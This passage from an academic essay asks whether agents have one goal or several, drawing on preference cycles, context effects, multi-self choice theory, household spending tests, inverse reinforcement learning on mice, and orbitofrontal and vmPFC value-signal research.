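Pitis observes that an agent only chooses between prospects that start from the same state. We could add 100 to every entry in the "thirsty" column without changing any choice made while thirsty. But such constants matter once the agent can influence its own needs. In the first table, melon is worth 7 when the animal is hungry and 10 when it is also thirsty, so an agent that maximized the table's entries would have a reason to make itself thirsty before eating melon. A coalition whose weights follow its needs has no such reason, and the merged agent avoids the problem because D counts becoming thirsty as a loss. Anyone who proposes one large utility function therefore has to say how it compares need states, and an experiment could then check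 the answer.

When the weights depend on the past, combining the evaluators into a single objective requires adding to the agent's state. Pitis's consistent agent has a single Markov objective as long as its state includes one extra number per evaluator, recording how far that evaluator's weight has shrunk. This takes far less memory than storing the whole history, but the extra numbers don't describe anything in the agent's surroundings.

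Even strict priorities can be written as a single sum. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) gave simulated robots a ranked list of subtasks, in which lower subtasks may not interfere with higher ones. They replaced each higher subtask's reward with 0 for every action close enough to that subtask's best and minus infinity for every other action, and added the reward of the lowest subtask. The sum respects the ranking, but minus infinity breaks the continuity axiom, because no prize can make up for even a tiny chance of it. To determine which actions are close enough, the algorithm must first learn separate Q-values for the higher subtasks. Since the single reward depends on these separate evaluators, it could hardly replace them as an explanation.

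The procrastinator shows that "always" is too strong. On the first day, it ranks playing once and then working above playing twice and then working. On the second day, having played once, it reverses that ranking. A utility function gives each complete history one number, however much detail the histories contain, so it can't produce both rankings. Pitis's extra numbers don't describe this agent either, because an agent that has them goes to work on the second day. Covering both rankings would require a utility function that depends on the day the agent is judging, which amounts to a different objective every day.

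## What an agent's choices can show about the number of its goals

When a comparator adds its evaluators' scores with fixed weights, the agent's choices cannot be used to determine how many evaluators it has. Other ways of combining scores do produce evidence of multiple evaluators in the agent's choices. The best-known example is a *preference cycle*, in which an agent chooses B over A and C over B, but also A over C.

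### Preference cycles

Suppose three evaluators score three options as follows.

| Option | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A comparator that adds the scores has no preference among these options. One that counts wins, like the apartment hunter who takes whichever apartment is better on more features, chooses B over A because the second and third evaluators score B higher. It also chooses C over B because of the first and third evaluators, and A over C because of the first and second. No set of three numbers can reproduce these choices, since B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. The agent is also easy to exploit. If it will pay a cent for each swap it prefers, it will have its original option back after three swaps and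 have lost three cents.

Both agents have the same three evaluators, so the cycle comes from the comparator, which ignores how strongly each evaluator prefers the winner. An agent without cycles may still be a coalition, and a coalition that meets the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem can't have cycles.

An agent whose choices form a cycle may also have only one goal. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' intelligence scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates score 6, 9 and 12 for intelligence and 18, 12 and 6 for experience. The first beats the second on experience and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the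 first on intelligence. The employer's only goal is to hire the best candidate, and the cycle comes from a fairly sensible way of dealing with unreliable scores.

Tversky looked for the same pattern in real choices, using five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before and was 1/24 more likely to win, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Cards showed each probability only as a sector of a disc, which made small differences easy to ignore. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who seemed most likely to produce cycles went on to compare every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One of them preferred each gamble to the next between 75 and 85 percent of the time, yet chose the first over the last only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices. Another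 student explained that he went by the payoff when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

### Cycles that come from changing circumstances

A majority cycle can also appear when an agent's preferences are never cyclical at any one moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, and just as often chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. She has a consistent ranking on each day, but the three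 rankings together produce a cycle.

A mixture of consistent rankings still has to obey a limit, known as the triangle inequality. If P(A, B) is the proportion of times the agent chooses A over B, then

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. So if someone's choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings, the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C, minus the rate of choosing A over C, can be at most 1. Jim's adviser is exactly at this limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If someone chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, such a mixture requires them to choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time, so it cannot explain a rate of 70 percent.

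Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. The student with the 15 percent figure broke the inequality six times, but with only 20 choices per pair, violations of that size could easily be due to chance. Only one of the eight students broke it to a statistically significant degree. The researchers then repeated the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students they had not preselected. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. The test detected about three quarters of the simulated alternatives they tried it on. Other attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment also failed to reproduce his pattern, according to *Risky decision making*.

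This is good evidence against widespread cycles, but it isn't evidence for a single goal. If we replace the adviser's three classrooms with three evaluators that take turns in control, all the percentages stay the same. An animal that prefers fries to sorbet when hungry and sorbet to fries when thirsty also has a mixture of consistent rankings. To tell the adviser from the three evaluators, Jim has to find out what makes the ranking change, which in the adviser's case is only her location.

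The order of the choices could also help. Birnbaum's comment on this method, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), points out that it assumes a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. If an evaluator instead stays in control for a while, choices made close together should fit the same ranking. Percentages calculated separately for each pair of options lose this information.

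Newer evidence also suggests that some cycles are real. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate real cycles from those caused by mistakes. People decide most slowly and make the most mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so a cycle caused by mistakes should usually include at least one slow choice. In one existing dataset, participants had on average 19.5 cycles out of a possible 95, and in 10.6 of those every choice was fast. In another, they had on average 47.2 out of a possible 306, and in 42.6 of those every choice was fast.

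Counting fast choices is only a rough check, because Jim's adviser could decide instantly every time and still produce a cycle. The full method combines response times with choice frequencies, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with consistent rankings can explain the cycles it identifies, even if the rankings vary from one choice to the next. In the most common cycles, people accept several small trades and then undo them with one large trade. For example, they repeatedly accept a slightly lower payoff for slightly better odds, then accept much worse odds to get the large payoff back. Tversky's students did the opposite, choosing the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Both patterns suggest that people compare payoffs and probabilities separately, but not that they have two goals, since a better payoff and better odds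 both serve the goal of winning money.

### Context effects

Adding an option can change how an agent chooses between the existing options. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. Then a third candidate, S, who is very similar to A, applies. In experiments of this kind, the share choosing A drops sharply, for example from 50 percent to 25 percent with S taking the other 25 percent, while the share choosing B hardly changes. This is called the *similarity effect*. If employers gave each candidate a fixed value and chose in proportion to those values, A and B would still be chosen equally often.

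Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, take context effects as a sign that people have no common currency. In their view, people compare options by "covering values," such as a job candidate's value as a researcher or as a teacher, and no higher value sets an exchange rate between them. For example, one candidate might have an h-index (a measure of citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while another has 40 and 7. A committee that cares only about research or only about teaching can choose easily, but one that cares about both has no way to decide whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. On this account, a choice reverses when the context changes which covering value a person has in mind.

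They also cite people's trouble putting a price on pain. The amount people will pay for relief depends heavily on how much money they have been given, which is odd if they can convert both pain and money into units of one value.

If there is no exchange rate between covering values, the size of an advantage is useless for trade-offs between them, and the comparator might as well use ranks. Removing a losing option can then change which option wins. In an example from Walasek and Brown, the first of three apartments ranks highest on three of seven features and the other two rank highest on two each, so the first wins. If the second apartment is removed, the third wins because it beats the first on four of the seven features.

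Such reversals are hard to avoid when a comparator receives only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions. The rule must produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to a third, and not let the same individual ranking always decide the result. Arrow had voters in mind, but the theorem applies equally to evaluators inside one agent. It does not apply if the comparator also uses how much each evaluator prefers one option to another, as the summing comparator does, and it may not apply if the individual rankings are similar enough in structure. A reversal is therefore better evidence about what reaches the comparator than about how many evaluators there are.

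Sripada replies that context effects rule out only one kind of common currency. Economists who use utility functions start from a person's choices and construct numbers that summarize them, which they can't do if the choices are inconsistent. Psychologists who speak of a common currency usually mean a quantity that the brain computes and that causes the choice. The brain need not compute the same value for an option in every context.

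One model of such a mechanism is *multi-attribute decision field theory*. A person's attention moves at random from one attribute to another. The person compares the options only on the attribute they are attending to, and each option's running total rises or falls with the result. The person chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold. When our employer thinks about work ethic, only B gains. When the employer thinks about personality, A and S both gain, and small random differences decide which is ahead. If attention is equally divided, B wins about half the time, and A and S share the other half.

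Sripada is right that one scale of value can produce a context effect, but this does not show that an agent with such a scale has a single goal. The model needs ratings of each candidate's personality and work ethic. It works the same way whether those ratings are two measures of one standard, such as usefulness to the company, or come from two evaluators that take turns adding to a running total.

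Walasek and Brown expect context effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people which attribute matters, such as a phone's battery life. That result would not settle the dispute, because the attention model makes the same prediction when attention stays on one attribute. A better test would vary the size of the advantages. In an example they take from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, a pregnant patient with a dangerous brain infection is offered a treatment that raises the risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Almost anyone would accept the treatment. Baron takes this as evidence of a trade-off, while Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule such as "ignore tiny risks" would lead to the same choice. We could ask about larger and larger risks of miscarriage until the patient refuses, once for a mild infection and once for a deadly one. Under the simple rule, the cutoff should be the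 same for both. If it is higher for the deadly infection, the patient is weighing one risk against the other.

### How many selves are too many

If we count cycles and reversals as the work of several selves, we need to know which choices several selves could not explain. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler (2002) answered this in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. In their model, an agent chooses one option from every possible menu, and a set of rankings explains its choices if, for each menu, at least one ranking places the chosen option above the others on that menu. For example, if the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available, the rankings A-B-C and C-A-B together explain all its choices.

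With n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough to explain an agent's choices. Let z be an option that the agent does not choose from the full menu. Each other option x gets a ranking with x first, z second and the rest in any order. If the agent chooses some x other than z from a menu, the ranking with x first explains the choice. If it chooses z, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with that option first and z second explains the choice. So for ten options, even if the agent chose at random, nine rankings can explain its choices from all 1,013 menus that contain at least two options.

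With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice from the three pairs and the full menu. Six of these patterns each fit a single ranking, and all 24 can be explained with two rankings. So an experimenter who offers an animal three foods and finds that "two drives" fit its choices has learned nothing from the fit, because two drives of this kind would have fitted any choices.

The claim becomes testable when the number of rankings is much smaller than the number of options. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also proved that, as the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain shrinks toward zero. It would be remarkable if two rankings explained an animal's choices among ten foods.

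These rankings never interact, since a different one can determine the choice from each menu. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen (2015) studied agents that combine their selves' utilities using a fixed rule, which can depend on the menu. They showed that, for a broad class of such rules, an agent generally needs at most five selves for each "mistake," which is roughly a departure from what a single ranking would choose. Combining the utilities therefore does not make the theory much harder to satisfy. An agent with four mistakes might need up to 20 selves, which would be a poor explanation of so few mistakes. The theory gains content when the researcher limits the number of selves before looking at the choices or, better still, has a reason to expect particular selves, such as hunger and thirst.

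### Refusing a trade in both directions

When an agent may keep what it has instead of being forced to choose, a coalition of evaluators can behave in a way that no single ranking of the options allows. Suppose a hunger evaluator and a thirst evaluator can each veto a trade. The hunger evaluator scores basket X at 3 and basket Y at 1, and the thirst evaluator scores X at 1 and Y at 3. The agent won't trade X for Y, because the hunger evaluator's score would fall, and it won't trade Y for X, because the thirst evaluator's score would fall.

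A single evaluator that is indifferent between X and Y might also refuse both trades, so we need a better version of X. Let X+ score 4 for hunger and 1 for thirst. The agent gladly trades X for X+, but it still refuses to trade Y for X+. A single scale of value can't produce these choices. If the agent refuses to trade X for Y, X is worth at least as much as Y, and if it refuses to trade Y for X+, Y is worth at least as much as X+. X would then be worth at least as much as X+, but the agent prefers X+ to X. Economists call such preferences *incomplete* because the agent doesn't prefer either of X and Y to the other and isn't indifferent between them.

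John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee is often a better model of such an agent than a single utility maximizer. *Selection processes for subagents* summarizes his argument using a market that accepts a trade only if it leaves no member worse off. This rule prevents anyone from exploiting the market through a series of trades. But the final allocation depends on what the members owned at the start, so in general no single utility function over outcomes describes the market.

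The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can protect itself without a committee if it never takes anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent could also be refusing trades because it dislikes change. If X and Y are about equally good, a general dislike of change strong enough to stop it trading Y for X+ should also stop it trading X for X+. But an agent that particularly dislikes switching from one kind of thing to another would look like a committee.

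Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a committee would be. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that its members would have a reason to agree on trades in advance. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with X or with Y. If it has X, someone will offer a basket worth 2 to hunger and 6 to thirst, and if it has Y, a basket worth 6 to hunger and 2 to thirst. Hunger would veto the first trade and thirst the second, so each evaluator would get 2 on average. If they agree beforehand to accept both trades, each gets 4 on average. A committee that makes every agreement of this kind acts on a weighted sum of its members' values, so its choices no longer show that it is a committee. Refusals in both directions therefore suggest that the evaluators can't bargain with one another. That may be true of hunger and thirst, but it is less likely to be true of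 a person with time to plan.

A commenter on *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that conflicts like these come from limited attention. We can't think about every aspect of a future at once, so the same future can be attractive when we think about one part and unattractive when we think about another. On this account, the "subagents" are different thoughts about one outcome. Decision field theory describes similar shifts of attention.

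### What couples buy

The most precise choice-based test for more than one decision-maker comes from the study of household spending. It makes different exact predictions for a household with one set of preferences and a household with two.

The test uses the *Slutsky matrix*, a table of how much the purchases of each good change when the price of each good changes. For example, the entry for bread and tea is how much more or less bread a household buys when the price of tea rises by a dollar and the household gets just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. The extra money keeps the household from being poorer, so the entry measures only the effect of the new prices.

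For one decider, the table must be symmetric, so the effect of tea's price on bread equals the effect of bread's price on tea. This is because both entries come from one function, the least amount of money the person needs to reach a given level of satisfaction. If tea becomes slightly more expensive, this amount rises in proportion to how much tea the person buys. The quantity of tea is therefore the function's slope with respect to the price of tea, and the quantity of bread is its slope with respect to the price of bread. Each entry measures how one slope changes with the other good's price, so both are the same second derivative taken in a different order, and the order doesn't affect the result.

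Suppose two partners share a budget and always take any chance to make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Their purchases then maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights reflect each partner's bargaining power, which can depend on prices and on who earns what. A price change can therefore also affect what they buy by shifting the weights.

For example, suppose that raising the price of either good by one unit ordinarily makes the couple buy 3 more units of the other. Raising the price of tea also moves one point of weight to the first partner, which makes the couple buy 2 more units of bread and 1 less of tea. The price of bread doesn't affect the weights. The couple therefore buys 3 + 2 = 5 more units of bread when the price of tea rises, but only 3 more units of tea when the price of bread rises, so the table is no longer symmetric.

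However, the asymmetry is restricted in form. Two partners have only one balance of power between them, so whichever price shifts it, the extra changes in purchases are in the same proportions, here 2 more units of bread for every unit less of tea. These extra changes therefore form a table of rank 1, and the whole table is the sum of a symmetric table and a table of rank 1.

This restricts what a couple can do only if there are at least five goods. With exactly five, it comes down to one equation. Take any four of them and write a₁₂ for the effect of the second good's price on the first good minus the effect of the first good's price on the second, and so on for the other pairs. For two deciders,

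a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0

Suppose the goods are bread, tea, clothes and fuel, numbered 1 to 4, and the differences for pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34 are 2, 2, 4, −1, −3 and −1. The left side is then −2 + 6 − 4 = 0, so the couple passes. If the last difference were 1, the left side would be 4, and a single shift of power between two partners could not explain the differences.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. For two-person households, they also rejected *income pooling*, the prediction that spending depends on the household's total income and not on which partner earns it. They did not reject any of the restrictions for two bargaining partners. The result for people living alone makes the rejection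 of symmetry much more convincing, because we would expect a general flaw in the method to produce asymmetry in their spending too. The failure to reject the two-partner restrictions is weaker evidence, because a test can also fail to reject a false theory when the data are too noisy.

The test works only if bargaining power changes. A couple with fixed weights maximizes one fixed sum, so its table is as symmetric as a single person's. The rank also measures the number of ways preferences shift, which may differ from the number of people. If one person's taste for luxuries depended on prices, that person's table could have the same form as a couple's.

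The deciders in the mathematics need not be people. An experimenter could give a rat a fixed number of lever presses and set how many it must spend for each portion of food or water. But if the rat's hunger and thirst stayed the same whatever those numbers were, the weights of its two drives would not change, and the table would be symmetric even if the rat had both drives.

### Fitting several reward functions to an animal

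Most animals never choose among goods with prices, but a record of their movements contains thousands of choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from such a record a reward function under which the behavior would make sense. Traditional versions assume that the reward function stays the same throughout. Newer versions let it change over time or look for several reward functions, so they appear to count an animal's goals directly.

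Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow (2022) introduced a method for inferring an animal's rewards from its behavior in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. They applied it to recordings of mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Some of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one of them. The method models the reward as a weighted sum of "goal maps," each of which assigns a reward to every location, and lets the weights drift over time. This resembles a coalition of drives in which each drive gives the options fixed scores and the drives' weights change with the animal's needs.

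Other methods model the animal as switching between reward functions. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2024), Hao Zhu and colleagues divided animals' behavior into segments, each with its own reward function. This predicted the behavior better than earlier methods, and they concluded that the animals' intentions change more in sudden steps than by gradual drift. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (2025), Jingyang Ke and colleagues also let behavior depend on what the animal did before. They described the thirsty mice in the labyrinth with three reward functions, one for getting water, one for going home and one for exploring.

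The conclusion that these mice have three goals depends partly on what the model includes about the mouse's situation. After the water port released a drop, it gave nothing more for 90 seconds, so a mouse that wanted only water would have a good reason to leave after drinking and come back later. If the model includes only the mouse's location, a second reward function is a good way to explain why the mouse is drawn to the port at one moment and not at the next. If the model also includes the time since the mouse drank, one reward function may be enough. Including thirst, which falls as the mouse drinks, could have the same effect. Ke and colleagues address part of this problem by letting behavior depend on the past, but only on the parts of the past that the model includes.

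Adding reward functions also improves a model's fit simply by making the model more flexible. In the labyrinth, each new map can add up to 127 adjustable numbers. The usual safeguard is to fit the model to some of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. This detects maps that merely fit noise, but not a map that compensates for a missing variable. The port's 90-second delay is the same in the held-out data, so the second map will still predict well there.

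A more direct check is to simulate a mouse that has one goal, gets thirsty at a realistic rate and has to wait 90 seconds between drops. If the method also finds three reward functions in the simulated mouse, finding three in a real mouse is not evidence of three goals.

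## Value signals recorded in the frontal cortex

An agent's choices usually fit several accounts of how many evaluators it has, so researchers have also looked for value signals in the brain. Most of the signals they have found come from two neighboring parts of the frontal lobes, the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which is low down and close to the midline. Researchers draw the border between them differently, and some count the inner part of the OFC as vmPFC. Many neuroscientists believe that the brain compares unlike goods by placing them on one scale, a *common currency*, and that one or both of these areas encode value on that scale.

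### Evidence for a common currency

The best-known evidence from single cells comes from Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006), who recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey's choices show that it is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. If value rises in proportion to the amount, two drops of grape are worth six drops of apple, and a cell that tracks value should fire at the same rate for both. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found cells that behaved this way.

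In people, most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Chib and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people making real purchasing decisions about food, other goods and money. Activity in one part of the vmPFC rose with the value of items in all three categories. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, concluded from a meta-analysis that a subregion of the vmPFC and OFC is the main area that represents value on a common scale.

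Sripada adds that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, predicts the rates at which people exchange one kind of good for another. If someone would swap a mug for four chocolate bars but not for three, a common currency requires the mug and the four bars to produce about equally strong signals.

However, an area can respond to the value of both food and money without using the same code for both. Each point in an fMRI image averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, and the usual analysis then averages over neighboring points. Suppose a snack that someone badly wants raises activity at two neighboring points by 3 and 1, and a DVD that they want just as much raises it by 1 and 3. The average rise is 2 in both cases, even though the patterns differ.

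In a later experiment, thirteen people in a scanner bid between €0 and €4 for an 80 percent chance of getting a snack, a sum of money or a "trinket" such as a book or DVD. To encourage honest bids, the researchers drew a random price for one item in each category at the end. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price, so bidding too high risked overpaying and bidding too low risked missing a bargain. The researchers then trained a computer program to tell high-value items from low-value ones by the pattern of brain activity. In the upper part of the vmPFC, a program trained on any one category also worked on the other two. In the inner part of the OFC, the pattern in one area revealed the value of snacks only, and the pattern in another revealed the value of trinkets only. The researchers found no such area for money, perhaps because money is worth only what it can buy.

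Different parts of the OFC may similarly track value for different senses. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* reports that activity in the vmPFC followed the value of both sounds and images. Activity in the outer part of the OFC followed the value of sounds, while activity further back followed the value of images.

We would expect a general code alongside specialized codes in a coalition whose evaluators send their scores to a comparator, but a single-goal agent could easily have both too. Estimating how much you will enjoy a sandwich takes different information from estimating how much you will enjoy a film. The categories in these experiments are kinds of goods, and the same drive or standard can apply to many kinds.

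### What a correlation with value shows

All these findings are correlations, and other things also rise and fall with value. One is *salience*, which is how important something is, whether good or bad. If an experiment offers only prizes of $0, $5 and $10, the most valuable prize is also the most salient, so no recording can separate the two. Adding losses separates them, because a $10 loss has the lowest value but is as salient as a $10 gain. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes an experiment that used this approach with 18 people expecting rewards or punishments. Activity in the vmPFC followed value but did not significantly follow salience, while activity in the ventral striatum followed both.

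Attention and vigor, which also rise with value, are harder to rule out. An experimenter can measure eye movements and reaction times and remove their effects statistically. But as Hayden and Niv point out, an animal can pay attention to something without looking at it.

Hayden and Niv also raise the less obvious possibility that a cell may respond to what an option is rather than how good it is. Suppose an experiment has three options and each cell fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each. Of the six possible orders of firing rate, one matches the order of value and one reverses it, so a third of the cells would seem to track value, half of them by firing less for better options. With five options, only 2 of the 120 possible orders would match or reverse the order of value. Hayden and Niv note that some real OFC cells fire more as value rises and others fire less, and that most have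 no clear relationship to value.

Some signals also depend on the alternatives. In early recordings by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, OFC cells fired weakly for a reward when the other reward on offer was better, and strongly for the same reward when the other was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the cells carry a preference that results from a comparison, rather than a value used to make one. Another explanation is that each cell has a maximum firing rate, so it adjusts its range to the rewards on offer. Other recordings have found responses that change less with the alternatives. If the cells do carry the result of a comparison, their firing is like the apartment hunter's count of wins.

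Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. A monkey learns that one picture means 0.2 ml of juice and that two others mean 0.1 ml each. If the cells represent value on a common scale, they should respond to the two 0.1 ml pictures together as they do to the 0.2 ml picture, even though the monkey has never seen that combination. Their response to a picture should also stay the same if the experimenter makes the monkey prefer it simply by showing it more often. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tested whether the responses add up.

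Passing this test would be good evidence of a scale, but not of a single goal. If a portion of juice is worth 1 to a hunger evaluator and 2 to a thirst evaluator, two portions are worth 2 and 4, so the total doubles from 3 to 6 and the coalition passes. The merged agent can fail even though it has only one objective. If it is short only of food, by 3 units, one unit of food is worth 5, but two are worth 8, not 10.

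### How the brain assembles a total

If a value signal in the vmPFC is a total, we can ask what goes into it. Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2013), in *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC*, studied this using T-shirts, each printed with a Korean word in a particular color and font. None of the 36 participants knew any Korean. They first rated how much they liked the look of each word and, separately, how much they liked the meaning of its English translation, which ranged from "hope" to "murder." Over the next two days, they learned what half the words meant and saw the other half just as often without learning their meanings. Finally, in a scanner, they rated how much they would like to own each shirt, knowing that they would receive one.

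The ratings for the shirts were close to a weighted sum of how much participants liked the words' meaning and how much they liked the look. When participants knew what the words meant, a shirt's rating rose by an average of 0.66 for each point of liking for the meaning and 0.17 for each point for the look. Liking both gave no significant bonus beyond the sum.

Activity in the vmPFC followed the participants' ratings of the shirts. It reflected both look and meaning for the words they had learned, but only look for the others. Activity in the right fusiform gyrus, which processes visual features, followed only the value of the look, while activity in a part of the left temporal lobe that processes language followed only the value of the meaning. Activity in both areas was correlated with activity in the vmPFC, but for the language area this was true only when the participants knew what the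 words meant.

Lim and colleagues also ruled out a simple explanation in terms of attention. People pay attention to words they love and words they hate, so activity that reflected attention should have been high for both "hope" and "murder" and low for neutral words. The activity they measured instead rose steadily from disliked words to liked ones. The evidence for specialization is weaker for the language area than for the visual one, because the difference between the language area's responses to meaning and to appearance was not statistically significant.

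The timing of value signals fits the idea that the brain builds an overall value from parts. Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people evaluated foods they liked or disliked. Signals related to value appeared first toward the back of the head, 150 to 250 milliseconds after the food came into view, and reached the front at 700 to 800 milliseconds.

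The weights in the total depend on what a person is trying to do. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews experiments in which researchers told people to consider the taste or healthiness of foods, or to choose the options they liked or the ones they disliked. Activity in the vmPFC changed with these instructions, and the paper concludes that this activity can reflect how well an option suits the current goal and not just how pleasant it is. The same signal can therefore reflect different standards a few minutes apart. Someone who follows both sets of instructions may still have one overriding goal, such as doing what the experimenter asks, but we can't determine that from the signal.

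Lim and colleagues point out that their scans can't show what individual cells do. Each cell in the vmPFC might represent the total value of a shirt, or some cells might represent only the value of its look and others only the value of its meaning. In the second case, the total would appear only because the scanner averages over both kinds of cell.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

Recording from single cells can separate these possibilities, although it has to be done in animals. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave two monkeys choices between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. Each drink appeared on a screen as two bars, one for sweetness and one for probability.

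The monkeys' choices fitted a weighted sum of sweetness and probability. This seems to suggest that they worked out a total for each drink and compared the totals, but they could have made the same choices without any totals. Suppose drink A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, and drink B scores 1 and 4. The totals are 6 and 5, so A wins by 1. A monkey could instead compare the drinks on each attribute, giving A a lead of 3 on sweetness and B a lead of 2 on probability. A again wins by 1. This always works when values add up, because

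(s_A + p_A) − (s_B + p_B) = (s_A − s_B) + (p_A − p_B)

Perkins and Rich varied the meaning of the bars to find out which comparison the monkeys were making. In some colors a taller bar meant a better drink, and in others it meant a worse one. If two bars follow opposite rules, the monkey has to translate one before putting them together, which should cause mistakes. On some trials, the two sweetness bars followed one rule and the two probability bars followed the other, so the monkey had to translate to add up a drink's own bars, but not to compare sweetness with sweetness or probability with probability. On other trials, both of one drink's bars followed one rule and both of the other drink's bars followed the opposite rule, so the monkey had to translate to make those comparisons, but not to add up a drink's own bars.

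Perkins and Rich first looked at about 21,000 trials on which one drink was both sweeter and more probable, and so was the right choice however the monkeys weighted the attributes. The monkeys made more mistakes when the rules made it harder to compare the same attribute across drinks, but not when the rules made it harder to add up a drink's bars. Choosing a drink that is better in both ways doesn't require adding, so these trials alone might exaggerate how much the monkeys relied on comparing attributes. But across all choices, including those that required a trade-off, the monkeys were also less consistent when the same attribute followed different rules for different drinks.

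Perkins and Rich recorded from 322 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), 163 in one monkey and 159 in the other. At any given time, about 10 percent of the cells followed the integrated value of the drink the monkey chose, meaning their firing either rose with both sweetness and probability or fell with both. Between 20 and 30 percent followed only one attribute of one drink. The researchers set the statistical thresholds so that both patterns were equally likely to appear by chance, so a stricter test for integrated value does not explain the difference. Almost no cells followed both attributes of the drink the monkey turned down, though we would expect some to do so if the OFC compared the total value of one drink with that of the other.

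The recordings also seemed to contain no comparison between attributes until Perkins and Rich took into account where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a sweetness bar, for example, some cells fired more the better that drink's sweetness was and less the better the other drink's was. They were roughly computing s_A − s_B. When the monkey looked at the other sweetness bar, the signs reversed, and the cells computed s_B − s_A. These two quantities average to zero, so an analysis that ignores gaze can miss the comparison completely.

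The effect is small, since no more than about 10 percent of the cells followed any one of these attributes at a given moment, but it seems to be real. It disappeared when Perkins and Rich shuffled the labels for which bar the monkey was looking at. When they simulated cells that ignored gaze, fewer than 1.5 percent appeared to follow it.

These results cast doubt on some earlier reports of total-value signals in the OFC. If sweetness and probability vary independently and contribute equally to total value, the correlation between sweetness and total value is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A cell that responded only to sweetness would therefore look much like a cell that responded to total value, unless the experimenter tested the attributes separately. Perkins and Rich suggest that signals others had interpreted as differences in total value may have been differences in attributes. They found integrated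 signals only late in the choice and only for the chosen drink, and they suggest that these signals reflect what the monkey expected to get and were not used to make the decision.

Perkins and Rich consider the evidence for comparison of integrated values stronger in the vmPFC than in the OFC. Their task also made it unusually easy to compare attributes, because every drink had a sweetness and a probability. Choosing between a drink and a warm place to sleep might well require an integrated value for each option.

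A monkey whose only goal was to get a good drink would still have to consider both the sweetness bar and the probability bar, because both are evidence about how good a drink it is likely to get. Considering both bars therefore does not show that a monkey has more than one goal.

### Whether the brain needs values to choose

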